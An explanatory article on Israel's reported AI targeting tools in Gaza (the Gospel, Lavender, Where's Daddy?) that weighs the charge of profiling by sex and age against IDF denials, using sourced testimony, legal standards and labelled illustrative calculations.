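# Israel's reported AI targeting systems in Gaza and the charge of profiling by sex and age

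## The profiling charge and the reports from Gaza

The Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy? are software tools that the Israeli military reportedly used to find targets in the Gaza Strip during the war that began in October 2023. In *‘Lavender’*, Yuval Abraham (2024) reported an Israeli intelligence officer's account of normally spending about 20 seconds on each person Lavender had marked before authorising a bombing, just long enough to make sure that the person was male. This detail made the tools a test case in an older argument about how armed forces treat men.

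Disarmament campaigners and others take this as evidence that military AI treats men as presumed fighters. The Israeli military denies much of the reporting. It calls Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and, in a statement quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless* (2024), "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". The dispute has continued since then, including in the 2026 film *NAZA*.

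Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) describes a separate function for each of the three tools. The Gospel (*Habsora* in Hebrew) processes surveillance data and produces lists of buildings and other structures to attack. Lavender scores residents of Gaza on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. Where's Daddy? tracks mobile phones and alerts officers when a marked person enters a particular place, often the family home.

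### Terms

In a 2019 discussion paper, Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises weapons, set out the idea of a target profile, the set of conditions under which a weapon with sensors will apply force. His simplest example is the anti-personnel landmine. Treaties define it as a device designed to explode at the presence or contact of a person, but a common type contains only a spring that gives way under anything heavier than about 10 kilograms, so a soldier, a child and a goat can all fit its profile. Moyes is concerned with the difference between what the profile covers and what the user means to hit, which a commander has to understand before using the weapon near civilians.

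A landmine uses weight as a proxy, a characteristic that stands in for the fact that matters. The proxy at issue in Gaza is sex, usually together with age. A military-age male is a man or older boy whom a force treats as a likely fighter because of his sex and apparent age. Moyes used the term "target profile" when writing about weapons that strike without anyone evaluating what the sensors have picked up. Gaza requires a wider definition, in which a target profile is the set of characteristics a system or force uses to decide that it may attack a person or object.

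The Israeli tools are not autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets themselves. Human Rights Watch, which has long sought a treaty ban on such weapons, classes the tools as data-processing systems because a person decides separately whether to attack. Emelie Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, treats Lavender as a decision-support system, meaning software that informs or recommends while people decide. How much this distinction means in practice depends on what the person does before approving an attack, which is why the reported 20-second reviews drew so much attention.

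The legal standard is distinction, the rule that attackers must tell fighters and military objects from civilians and civilian objects, and attack only the former. Under Article 50 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, an attacker must treat a person as a civilian if there is doubt about whether they are one. Neither Israel nor the United States has ratified the protocol, though Human Rights Watch regards the presumption as part of the laws of war in general. A force that assumes an unidentified man is a fighter reverses the presumption, so that someone has to show he is a civilian, possibly after he is dead.

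### Where the charge came from

The charge grew out of the American drone campaigns in Pakistan and Yemen, especially signature strikes. In these, US forces attacked people whose identities they had not confirmed, because what they observed about them matched a pattern, or "signature", that suggested militancy. They may have made up most of the strikes in those campaigns. The Obama administration did not discuss signature strikes publicly, so reporters pieced the signatures together from remarks by mostly anonymous officials.

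ProPublica's *How Does the U.S. Mark Unidentified Men in Pakistan and Yemen* collects these remarks, and nearly all describe conduct: unknown people assembling a car bomb in a compound, convoys that looked like those of al-Qaeda leaders on the run, and armed men getting into pickup trucks and heading for the Afghan border. The exception came from Cameron Munter, a former US ambassador to Pakistan, whom the Daily Beast quoted in November 2012 as saying, "The definition is a male between the ages of 20 and 40." This is one diplomat's summary, and it doesn't fit well with the other remarks. Officials described stricter rules for Yemen, which often required a plot against Americans.

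The better-known evidence concerns how the dead were counted. In May 2012 Jo Becker and Scott Shane of the New York Times reported that the administration's method in effect counted "all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants" unless explicit intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Many Civilians Are Killed by U.S. Drones* reproduces the passage in which counterterrorism officials defended this as simple logic, reasoning that people in an area of known terrorist activity, or in the company of a senior al-Qaeda operative, are probably up to no good.

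The White House declined to comment on the story on the record when ProPublica asked. ProPublica's *Dissecting Obama’s Standard on Drone Strike Deaths* reports that an official, speaking anonymously, confirmed a narrower practice. If men of fighting age were in a house where the US knew that people were building explosives or plotting an attack, the government assumed that all of them were involved. The method would explain why a senior official put civilian deaths from drones in Pakistan under Obama in single digits, while outside organisations put them in the high double digits.

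The Obama administration denied in 2013, and again in 2016, that it considered every military-age male near a target a combatant. The Intercept's *Obama Administration Finally Releases Its Dubious Drone Death Toll* (2016) contrasts the denial with years of contrary reporting, including a Los Angeles Times report from the same week in which former military and intelligence officials said the practice had been real until recently.

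People almost immediately confused a rule for counting the dead with a rule for choosing whom to kill. The Times had described a way of counting deaths, but Gabor Rona of Human Rights First, reacting to the story, told ProPublica that it was new to hear that being in a certain place at a certain age could "make you targetable". *Sex and Drone Strikes*, a 2014 paper from Article 36 and Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of a women's peace organisation, more carefully separates the count after a strike from two things that might happen before one. Planners might use maleness as part of a signature, or they might presume that men standing near a target are militants, in which case those men's deaths would not weigh against the strike at all.

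The paper also makes a good point about the 2013 denial, which ruled out sex as sufficient on its own but left open whether it was one factor among several. Its statistical evidence is weaker. Of 701 people killed by drones in Pakistan whom the Bureau of Investigative Journalism had identified by August 2014, 579 were male. Strikes that hit only fighters would also have killed mostly men, so the figure cannot distinguish profiling from accurate targeting.

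The disagreement is over whether a statistical tendency can settle an individual case. *Sex and Drone Strikes* objects to using sex as a targeting criterion even if most men in an area were militants, because people don't choose their sex and the criterion strips a whole section of society of its protection from attack. The officials' "simple logic" is an argument from probability, but Article 50 is meant for cases where probability leaves doubt.

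### From drones to software

*Sex and Drone Strikes* had already warned that blanket categories would set a precedent for weapons with more autonomy in identifying targets. Lauren Wilcox argued in *Embodying Algorithmic War* (2017) that drone warfare's reliance on data reproduces judgements about gender and race instead of removing them. Sarah Shoker wrote a book on the subject, *Military-Age Males in Counterinsurgency and Drone Warfare* (2021).

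Katherine Chandler (2021), in *Does Military AI Have Gender*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, described how a program might acquire the presumption. If developers trained a program to tell fighters from civilians using records from the war in Afghanistan, where sex and age had been deciding factors in whether a person was an acceptable target, it would probably learn that military-age men are potential targets and that women and children are not. The program would then apply soldiers' judgements from one war as a general rule, which would put civilian men at risk. Deleting sex and age from the data would not necessarily help, since clothing or signs of weapons can carry much of the same information. Chandler, citing Shoker, added that such a program could also overlook women who fight.

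An article on Just Security, a law and policy site, described a feedback loop in which a targeting program starts from data that equate military-age men with combatants, and each strike then adds data that are even more biased. The American counting method suggests how this could happen. If an army records every man it kills as a fighter, training a program on those records would reinforce the presumption that men are fighters.

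These arguments were all about what software might do. Chandler described military AI as still in the early stages of research and development, and the Afghan example was hypothetical.

Critics have applied the profiling charge to Gaza in two forms. The first is that armed forces wrongly presume that civilian men are fighters. The second is that software makes this presumption faster and harder to see, because a score or a list of names does not show the reasons behind it. The two claims need different evidence. If an officer checks only a target's sex, that is evidence about the officer's procedure, and perhaps about the orders behind it. Showing that a program itself relies on sex or age would require its data, its design or a good sample of its results.

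### The reports of 2023 and 2024

The Gospel's existence was not in dispute, because the Israeli military had publicised it. In a post of 2 November 2023, the military described a system that rapidly produced targets, with a human analyst deciding whether to pass each recommendation on to forces in the field.

Later that month, +972 Magazine published *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a joint investigation with its Hebrew-language sister publication, Local Call. The title comes from a former intelligence officer, who said that the emphasis was "on quantity and not on quality". The report draws on interviews with seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community, as well as Palestinian testimony, data and documents from Gaza, and official statements. Some of the seven described earlier campaigns, which matters for claims about what changed after 7 October.

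The claim about speed has on-the-record support. Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, had said openly that an AI-based targeting division generated 100 new targets a day during the 2021 fighting in Gaza, whereas the army had at times produced 50 in a year. How carefully anyone examined the targets remained in dispute. The military told +972 Magazine that it follows international law and attacks only military targets, and that Hamas places its fighters and equipment among civilians.

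The November report was only indirectly relevant to profiling because it was mainly about buildings. But many of those buildings were homes, and a home went on the list because a suspected militant lived there. That raised the question of how the army had come to suspect him.

The Guardian reported on the Gospel in December 2023. According to a summary in Mind.ua's *Israel uses artificial intelligence "Gospel" to strike Hamas*, the Israeli military had a database of between 30,000 and 40,000 suspected militants. Geoff Brumfiel (2023) covered the system for the American broadcaster NPR in mid-December, in *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza*. NPR had not independently verified the +972 account, and the military did not directly answer its questions about the Gospel. Tal Mimran, a law lecturer who had worked for the Israeli government on targeting, told Brumfiel that the Gospel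 could recommend individual fighters as well as equipment and command posts. His account blurs the usual distinction between the Gospel, which finds structures, and Lavender, which finds people.

Lavender became public on 3 April 2024, when +972 and Local Call published Abraham's investigation. It is based on interviews with six anonymous intelligence officers who had served during the war and been directly involved in using AI to generate targets, so they were closer to the events than some of the November sources. They said that in the first weeks of the war the army relied almost completely on Lavender, which marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The same article revealed another system, called Where's Daddy?

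The Guardian also reported on Lavender, but +972 had shared its sources' accounts with the newspaper, as Fortune (2024) noted. Three outlets therefore based their stories on the testimony of the same six people. The sources' agreement with one another is some evidence for their account, and officers who used a secret system are in a position to know how they used it. But the Guardian's report does not independently confirm that account, and the detail about the 20 seconds comes from only one of the six.

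Human Rights Watch confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool that does what Where's Daddy? reportedly does, but did not confirm how the tool works. It also found a presentation from February 2023, months before the war, in which the head of data science at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described a program that rates people by their suspected association with a militant group. Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. The claim that Israel had software for scoring people therefore has an on-the-record Israeli source, but the only source for the 20-second check is still one anonymous officer.

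## How Lavender reportedly scored people, and what Israel says it is

The officers who spoke to Abraham described a process that began with surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. Developers trained Lavender on information about people whom the military already believed to be members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group. The program learned which characteristics these people shared, searched for them in the rest of the population, and gave almost every resident a suspicion score from 1 to 100. Officers set a score threshold, and anyone above it could become a target. Four of the six officers gave the figure of 37,000 marked people. The military denied that such a kill list existed.

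A list of 37,000 people includes about one in 62 residents. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024), in *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, says Hamas has tens of thousands of militants, so the list's length alone does not show that officers padded it. Whether the right people were on the list depends on the characteristics the program learned, the examples it learned them from, and the threshold for inclusion.

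### The characteristics

The officers' testimony is the only direct evidence about Lavender's own features, the characteristics it used to score people. That testimony is limited and comes mostly from their examples of mistakes. They said Lavender sometimes flagged people whose communication patterns resembled those of known militants, including police officers, civil defence workers and militants' relatives. They said it also flagged people who shared a militant's name and nickname, or who used a phone that had once been a militant's. These last errors look more like mistaken identity than similar behaviour. Communication patterns evidently counted towards the score, but none of the officers listed the features or said how much each one mattered.

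A fuller list comes from a 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, a commander of Unit 8200, published under the name "Brigadier General Y.S." Sariel recommended building a "target machine" that would use hundreds or thousands of features, such as being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. People would choose the features at first, and the machine would later find its own. The book is good evidence of what a senior officer thought such a machine should do, but Abraham notes that it does not name Lavender. Sariel's proposed machine and Lavender are easy to confuse. Fortune, for instance, gives a list of Lavender's training data, including photos and social media connections, and attributes it to the intelligence sources, but the list closely matches one Abraham quotes from Sariel.

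If Lavender used changes of phone and address, the war would have made both much less informative. The fighting displaced almost the whole population, and one of the officers said Palestinians change phones all the time in wartime.

Human Rights Watch acknowledges that nobody without access to the tool can fully know which data raise a person's score. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, makes the same point about the reported claims in general.

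### Positive-unlabeled learning

How the scores were calculated is a matter of inference. Human Rights Watch bases its account on the February 2023 talk from Unit 8200, whose speaker the Israeli press identified as Colonel Yoav. He said the software was "for finding new terrorists" and that the unit first used it in Gaza in 2021. According to The Jerusalem Post, he said the unit started with known subgroups, worked out their close circle of personal connections, calculated relevant features and ranked the results. He also said new digital methods helped produce 200 new targets during the 2021 fighting.

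Human Rights Watch concludes that the software used positive-unlabeled learning, but leaves open whether the software was Lavender or a related tool. There is some reason to think it was a related tool. Abraham reports that the military developed Lavender to produce human targets in the current war, and a search that starts from a close circle sounds narrower than one that scores nearly everyone. In the interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak (2026) state as fact that Lavender uses the method, but the public evidence does not establish this.

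Most programs that sort things into two classes learn from examples of both. A spam filter, for instance, learns from messages that people have labelled as spam or genuine. An army may have a list of people it believes are fighters, but it is unlikely to have a comparable list of confirmed civilians. Positive-unlabeled learning is designed for this situation, in which the program has some positive examples and a large unlabelled group that contains both fighters and civilians.

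In an invented town of 1,000 adults, 50 are fighters, and the army knows of ten of them. The other 990 people, 40 fighters and 950 civilians, are unlabelled. Eight of the ten known fighters share a chat group with another militant, compared with 127 of the 990 unlabelled people. Six of the ten have recently changed phones, compared with 214 of the 990. Both characteristics are more common among the known fighters, so both raise a person's score, and the chat group raises it more.

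If the unknown fighters behave like the known ones, 32 of the 127 unlabelled people in the chat groups are fighters and 95 are civilians. Only a tenth of civilians are in such a group, but civilians outnumber fighters in the town by so much that they still make up three-quarters of the matches.

The method works well only if the known examples are typical of the people the army is looking for. In Gaza, they may not have been. Most of the people Lavender marked were supposedly junior militants, and a senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war. If the known examples were mainly commanders, the program would have searched for junior fighters who behaved like commanders. The officers did not say how the examples divided by rank, so this is a concern about the method and not a reported fault.

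### Moving the threshold

In the same town, the list grows as officers lower the threshold. At the highest threshold, it contains only people with both characteristics. A lower one adds people who are in the chat group but haven't changed phones, and the lowest also adds people who have changed phones but aren't in the chat group.

| Who is on the list | People listed | Fighters | Civilians | Unknown fighters missed |
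|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both characteristics | 38 | 19 | 19 | 21 |
| Plus chat group only | 127 | 32 | 95 | 8 |
| Plus changed phone only | 303 | 37 | 266 | 3 |

Lowering the threshold flags more fighters, but also more civilians for each fighter added. The first step adds 13 fighters and 76 civilians, and the second adds 5 fighters and 171 civilians. These numbers are not an estimate of Lavender's accuracy, which the officers put at about 90 percent. They show why a single accuracy figure is of limited use, since it applies only to the threshold at which it was measured.

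B. said that commanders pressed for more targets, and that on days when nobody left on the list had a high enough rating, "we attacked at a lower threshold". He said the number peaked at 37,000 and kept changing, depending on "where you set the bar of what a Hamas operative is". At times a broader definition included police officers and civil defence personnel, whom B. considered a waste of bombs because they helped Hamas govern but did not really endanger soldiers.

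B. seems to be describing two different adjustments. An officer can lower the score threshold, which includes people who less closely resemble the system's examples of operatives but doesn't change anyone's score. A developer can also broaden the definition of an operative, which changes those examples and therefore the scores.

### Who counted as a Hamas operative

One of Abraham's sources had worked with the data science team that trained Lavender. He said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers in the training data, along with employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants. He objected that the program would then learn to associate civilian communication patterns with militancy and apply this to the whole population.

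Suppose three of the ten "known fighters" in the invented town are really rescue workers, who phone one another after every air strike. Making many calls after a strike would then raise a person's score. Other rescuers would move up the list, and so might ambulance drivers and hospital staff. Raising the threshold would not reliably remove them, because their scores would be close to those of the fighters the program was meant to find.

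Another officer called the line between operatives and other people "a vague boundary." He asked whether someone who helps Hamas without being paid is an operative, and whether someone who has left the group still counts as one.

The IDF's published definition is narrower than the one the officers described. Its procedures allow analysts to identify a person as a target if he belongs to an organised armed group, such as Hamas's military wing, or takes a direct part in hostilities. Working for a Hamas-run government does not in itself meet either test. If the testimony about the training data is right, the developers trained the program on a broader category than the one the IDF says it may attack.

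### Sex and age as possible inputs

None of the officers in Abraham's article names sex as an input to Lavender, and it is not among the features he quotes from Sariel's book. Only one officer mentions age, saying that Lavender had marked some minors. The officer explained that operatives were normally over 17 "but that was not a condition". This suggests that the list had no minimum age, but it doesn't show whether a person's age affected their score.

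The sex check indirectly suggests that developers had not reliably limited the list to men, since it would otherwise have had little purpose. Officers confirmed that a marked person was male because the army assumed that the armed groups had no women in their military wings, so a woman on the list had to be a mistake. But the check does not prove that Lavender gave women high scores. One officer said that people in Gaza pass their phones to friends or wives, so a woman's voice on the line might only mean that a marked man had given his phone away.

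The Guardian's report, which Ednews reposted, refers to 37,000 Palestinian "men", while Abraham writes "Palestinians". Both draw on the same testimony, so the difference in wording does not show who was on the list.

As Chandler warned, leaving sex out of the data may not keep it from affecting the results. Suppose that half the invented town's 500 men belong to a football chat group and none of its 500 women do. All the fighters are men, and half of them belong too, including five of the ten known fighters. Only about a quarter of the unlabelled population belongs, so the program would treat membership as suspicious, even though civilian men are just as likely to belong as fighters are. Membership would be a proxy for being male, and civilian men in the group would get higher scores because of it. Age could affect scores in a similar way, through the apps that people of a certain age use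 or the places they go.

The method makes this possible, but nobody has reported that it happened with Lavender. It would be most likely if nearly all the known militants were men and the developers compared them with the whole population. Comparing them only with other men would largely remove the effect of sex.

### The Gospel

The Gospel is less relevant to the charge because it marks objects rather than people. The IDF says it combines separate datasets and suggests physical objects for an analyst to investigate because they are more likely to be linked to an armed group. Ynet, summarising a Washington Post report, mentions hundreds of predictive algorithms, as well as image recognition that helps soldiers spot small changes in terrain on satellite pictures. Human Rights Watch thinks the Gospel probably uses positive-unlabeled learning too, but has less information about it.

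Profiling by sex or age does not apply to tunnels or rocket launchers, but it could affect which homes the Gospel marks as targets. If the military suspected a man of being a militant partly because he was male, that suspicion could lead the Gospel to mark his home, endangering everyone who lived with him. Human Rights Watch lists the family homes of suspected militants among the Gospel's reported targets. Other reported targets are "power targets", civilian structures that the army reportedly attacks to shock the population into putting pressure on Hamas, and the profile of any individual resident hardly matters in choosing them.

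### Israel's account

In its April 2024 statement to the Guardian, the IDF called Lavender "simply a database". It also denied using any AI that "identifies" militants or "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist".

The IDF's description of Lavender as a database fits much of the testimony. A database can hold scores, whether Lavender or another program calculated them. The intelligence sources the IDF lists, such as intercepted communications and aerial images, are the kind of surveillance data the officers meant. The IDF also insists that the database is not a list of confirmed operatives, which fits the testimony too, since a high score is an estimate and does not confirm that someone is an operative.

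The denial about prediction is much harder to reconcile with what Colonel Yoav, an IDF officer, had said 14 months earlier. He described ranking people by their likeness to known militants, which is prediction in the ordinary machine-learning sense. Israel Defense, in *IDF used artificial intelligence to expose Hamas commanders*, reported him as saying that the unit's AI system had identified commanders of Hamas missile units in 2021. The IDF could reply that it had stopped using the software by April 2024, or that only a human analyst "identifies" anyone. The IDF gave neither explanation in its statement, and the second would not explain its denial about prediction.

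The IDF's longest account of the tools, published in June 2024 and last updated on 19 October 2026, does not repeat that denial. It calls Lavender a "general-purpose database" and denies that either Lavender or the Gospel selects targets autonomously. The IDF had taken the same position on 1 October in its response to *NAZA*. Ben Kimon (2026) reported in *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at ‘NAZA’ film* that the IDF described Lavender as a database that assists analysts, "not a database of targets approved to strike", and said that AI had never independently selected targets. Both statements could be true of a program that scored 2.3 million people and gave officers the results, because they address who makes the decision and not whether software rates people.

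The IDF and Abraham's sources also differ over whose data Lavender holds. The IDF refers to data about operatives in terrorist organisations, while Abraham's sources said that almost everyone in Gaza had a score. But the IDF also says that being listed in the database is not enough to identify someone as a terrorist, which implies that the database can include people whose membership in such an organisation nobody has established.

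In its October response, the IDF objected that the film's interviewees mostly knew about the early, intelligence stages of targeting and were guessing about the rest. The film draws on interviews with 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, and +972 Magazine's *‘NAZA’* (2026) explains that some of their testimony had already appeared in the magazine's earlier investigations. The objection gives some reason to doubt what they say about the approval of strikes, but less reason to doubt their descriptions of Lavender, because scoring people is part of the intelligence stage, where most of them worked.

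## The check that a target was male, and the approval of strikes

Somebody had to approve each target before a strike, even if the suspicion score was high. Abraham's sources said that when Lavender marked a suspected junior militant, the only human check the army required before bombing his home was for an officer to make sure that the target was male. Abraham does not say how many sources told him this, and the details come from B. alone.

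B. said officers at first did more checks to make sure the machine "didn't get confused". Once they found that Lavender was usually right, they checked only the target's sex, which they could quickly tell from the person's voice. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, got through dozens a day, and had "zero added value as a human" beyond giving a stamp of approval.

Since the army assumed that all the fighters were men, officers took a woman's voice to mean that Lavender had probably made a mistake. In their accounts of the check, they don't say whether they then dropped the target or looked for a man who might have lent her the phone. A man's voice showed that a man was using the phone, but not that he was the man Lavender had scored or that he was a fighter.

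The IDF says its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definition. But the officers said the army itself had approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, and had in effect asked them to treat a marking as an order. The two accounts conflict over what the orders were, as well as over how carefully officers worked.

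The reported shortcut applied to junior suspects. One officer who defended it said that verification was worth an officer's time only when the target was a senior commander. The shortcut may also have been short-lived, although the officers' dates are hard to reconcile. An officer called E. said that the mass bombing of junior militants lasted only a week or two at the start of the war and stopped mainly to save munitions. But the approval to rely on Lavender came about two weeks into the war, and another officer said that some weeks later the army began tracking everyone Lavender had marked. The sources said that by April 2024 the army had stopped mass-producing junior targets, partly because of American pressure.

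None of the officers describes a check on age. One said that Lavender had marked some minors but gave no number. A boy whose voice had broken could have passed the sex check. As an example of a common mistake, B. described a militant who had given his phone to his son.

### What the check could catch

Checking that a target was male might remove few mistakes, as an illustrative calculation shows. The officers gave the figures of 37,000 people on the list and a 10 percent error rate, but the share of women among the errors is invented.

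If Lavender wrongly marks 10 percent of 37,000 people, it makes 3,700 errors. Suppose that 5 percent of those 3,700 people are women. A perfect sex check removes the 185 women and leaves 3,515 wrongly marked men on a list of 36,815, so the error rate falls only from 10 percent to about 9.5 percent. The check does better if more of the errors are women:

| Share of errors who are women | Women removed | Wrongly marked men left | Remaining error rate |
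|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 185 | 3,515 | 9.5% |
| 25% | 925 | 2,775 | 7.7% |
| 50% | 1,850 | 1,850 | 5.3% |

The last row shows roughly what would happen if Lavender's mistakes were adults picked at random. About one target in 19 would still be wrong after the check. B.'s testimony suggests a lower share of women among the mistakes, because he said most of them happened when a militant had passed his phone to a son, an older brother or "just a random man". But he may have been thinking only of the mistakes that got past the check, which would nearly all have been men.

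The 10 percent figure is rough because it comes from a sample of several hundred marked people whom intelligence staff checked by hand. If they checked 300, sampling error alone means the true rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 13 percent, or roughly 2,500 to 5,000 people on a list of 37,000.

The staff's definition of an error matters more. Abraham treats the 10 percent as people who did not belong to Hamas's military wing, but he also writes that the sample tested whether Lavender had correctly identified a person's "affiliation with Hamas", which is a looser standard. If the staff used the broad definition of an operative that some of the officers complained about, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct identification. The figure also leaves out relatives who died in a strike on a correctly identified militant. It may leave out the phone mix-ups too, since checking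 the names on a list wouldn't necessarily reveal who was carrying each phone weeks later.

One officer said there was no "zero-error" policy and that the army treated mistakes statistically. B. partly defended this approach, saying he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. This is a reasonable argument for using a score, but it doesn't explain why officers stopped checking what the score was based on.

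### From approval to the family home

Officers then used tracking software such as Where's Daddy? to find the man. According to the sources, these programs followed thousands of people at once, and when a tracked person came home, a targeting officer marked the house for bombing. The army attacked men at home because they were easier to find there. Its surveillance systems could automatically link people in Gaza to their family homes.

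At first the army tracked several thousand people, including members of Hamas's special forces, its anti-tank operatives and anyone who had entered Israel on 7 October. Later it added the people Lavender had marked. Fairly low-ranking officers could decide whom to add. One recalled adding about 1,200 new targets on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen, and said that in retrospect it seemed like a serious decision.

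Striking targets at home largely determined who else died. An officer called A. gave the example of a house with one operative and ten civilians. The civilians would usually be women and children, he said, so most of the people killed were too. A woman's sex might keep her off the target list, but she could still be killed if she lived with a man who was on it. Abraham cites UN figures showing that 6,120 of the people killed in the first month, more than half the total, belonged to 1,340 families. This fits a policy of bombing homes, but it doesn't show how the army chose which homes to bomb.

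Three sources said the army used only unguided bombs against junior militants, to save more expensive weapons. Such a bomb could bring down a small building on everyone inside. The IDF replied that unguided bombs are standard in developed militaries, that its aircraft calculate a precise release point for them, and that the clear majority of its munitions are precision-guided. The last claim could be true of the whole campaign even if the sources are right about junior targets.

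### The civilian-harm allowance

B. said his approval of a man was still "subject to an examination of collateral damage". Two sources said that in the first weeks of the war the army set a limit on how many civilians it would accept killing alongside a junior militant. One put the limit at 15 and the other at 20. The sources said the limit applied regardless of the suspect's age or military importance, and that the army had previously allowed no civilian deaths in strikes on low-ranking militants. The army reportedly accepted more than 100 civilian deaths on several occasions when the target was a battalion or brigade commander.

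The allowance is separate from the score threshold, which controls who goes on the list. If a man already on the list lives with nine relatives, lowering the threshold makes no difference to him. But officers can bomb the house while the whole family is there if the allowance is 15, and cannot if it is five. B. said that officers hardly counted who was in a house during the first week, and that the allowance then fell to five, "which made it really difficult for us to attack", before rising again.

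The IDF said its bombing of 2 December 2023 was aimed at Wisam Farhat, the commander of Hamas's Shuja'iya Battalion. B. said officers knew it would kill more than 100 civilians. Another source said the army authorised about 300 civilian deaths to kill Ayman Nofal, a brigade commander, in Al-Bureij refugee camp on 17 October. A resident said that strike destroyed 16 to 18 houses, and a paramedic counted 50 to 70 casualties on the first day. For comparison, Abraham quotes Peter Gersten, a deputy commander in the American-led campaign against ISIS, who said the equivalent limit on civilian deaths would have been 30 for Osama bin Laden and was typically zero for a low-level commander.

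In its 2024 statement, the IDF rejected the idea of a standard allowance and said its procedures require assessing military advantage and expected civilian harm individually for each target.

### NAZA

The dispute grew in September 2026, when *NAZA*, which Abraham directed with Rachel Szor, premiered at the Venice Film Festival. It consists mainly of night-time interviews with 24 Israeli soldiers and officers. The title is a Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA* (2026) defines the term as the estimated number of civilians a strike could kill, while Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage* defines it as the number of deaths the IDF deems acceptable. Much of the argument about the film depends on which of these numbers the witnesses saw.

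The National (2026) quotes a witness as saying, "Twenty Naza became a benchmark." The highest approval he could recall allowed the killing of 500 civilians in an attack on one target. The figure of 20 matches the 2024 article, but the match is weak corroboration because the film reuses some earlier testimony and the same person may be speaking in both.

Crispian Balmer (2026), in *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film*, reported that officers in the film also said the army could launch an air strike after hearing nothing more than "daddy's home" through a child's phone. If so, the army used audio from phones, as well as their location, to find people at home.

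According to Screen Daily, a film trade magazine, the film says that the army considered a "15% error rate" acceptable. This does not show a rise from Lavender's 10 percent, because the 15 percent was a limit on what the army would tolerate and the 10 percent was a measurement. The two figures may also cover different kinds of error, since the magazine separately mentions strikes on the wrong house and on homes where the target was absent. Abraham told the magazine that mistakes were not the main issue, because the army killed civilians "in a calculated way, with full knowledge".

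Neither Balmer's report nor the directors' own essay in +972 Magazine mentions the sex check, for which the 2024 article remains the main evidence.

### Israel's reply

In i24NEWS's *IDF* (2026), a military official described targeting as a seven-stage process. An analyst gathers and compares intelligence, and a separate intelligence officer verifies it and decides whether to designate the target. Staff outside intelligence then plan the strike, and military lawyers review the plan. An operational commander weighs expected civilian harm against military advantage and approves, restricts or rejects the strike. An approved strike may still be cancelled because of further surveillance just beforehand. Another unit reviews the results afterwards.

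The official said the film's witnesses had all worked at the first stage. They might have seen a high early estimate of civilian deaths and assumed the strike went ahead on that basis, when planners had since lowered the estimate by changing the weapon or timing, or by using newer evacuation data. This is a plausible explanation for a claim such as the one about 500 deaths.

The official's account of the approval stages is a weaker answer to the testimony about the sex check. Deciding whether a man is a legitimate target belongs to the second stage, which is still intelligence work. The later stages, as described, mostly concern how to carry out the strike and whether the harm is justified. If an officer wrongly designated a civilian after listening to his voice for 20 seconds, a planner or commander might not notice.

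In its formal reply on 1 October, reported by Ben Kimon, the IDF said that it had never planned, approved or carried out a strike in Gaza expected to kill 500 civilians "or anything close to that number". It also said that its directives had never automatically authorised strikes that put a fixed number of civilians at risk, such as 20 for a junior operative or 200 for a senior commander. The first denial clearly covers 500 deaths, but it is less clear whether it covers the 300 that the army reportedly accepted in the strike on Nofal.

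The two sides may be describing the same numbers when they discuss fixed allowances for civilian deaths. The official told i24NEWS that the witness had probably confused permission to kill a certain number of civilians with the number above which a more senior commander must approve the strike. That fits A.'s statement in 2024 that officers could accept 20 civilian deaths "even without special permission". The Jerusalem Post's *IDF targeting decision made by highly trained human operatives, not AI* also refers to an IDF formula for acceptable civilian deaths per Hamas official, but never describes it as automatic approval. The two sides disagree about strikes below the limit. The IDF says that commanders judged each one individually, while A. said that in practice the principle of proportionality "did not exist".

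### What the witnesses could know

Jamie Shapiro (2026) reported in *NAZA used Gaza war evidence from staff not fully qualified to testify* that the IDF also criticised the film for leaving out planners, legal advisers and the commanders who approve strikes. The Guardian, which produced the film, replied the same day that the participants were not all junior officers from the early stages, and that they included people involved in operations and final authorisation.

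Mark Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, quotes this answer and objects that the newspaper had repeatedly described the witnesses as intelligence officers. The directors say that most of them were, which is compatible with the Guardian's answer. The IDF's formal reply was more cautious than the official had been, saying only that interviewees "usually" describe the early stages. The directors' essay describes an officer who knew that families were at home and then gave the clearance to bomb them. "Clearance" could mean confirming a target rather than ordering the strike, so Zlochin's point that intelligence officers don't make the final decision still matters.

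A separate New York Times investigation, *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians*, provides better evidence about the later stages. It drew on dozens of military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, more than 25 of whom had helped vet, approve or strike targets. It found that Israel had severely weakened its safeguards for civilians and routinely failed to review civilian harm after strikes. This supports the claim that approval became looser, whether or not B.'s account of the 20 seconds is accurate.

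The Guardian says it checked the film's testimony against leaked classified documents, investigations of individual strikes and other confidential sources. Outsiders cannot repeat those checks. In *The Real “NAZA”* (2026), written for the pro-Israel media watchdog HonestReporting, Rachel O'Donoghue complains that the newspaper cites more than 100 sources but has published little that anyone else can verify. The IDF similarly calls the film's claims "general and unverifiable" in i24NEWS's *'The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts'* (2026), because the film's accounts of strikes give no specific targets, dates, locations or casualty figures. The IDF had not received a copy of the film and relied partly on a representative who attended a public screening.

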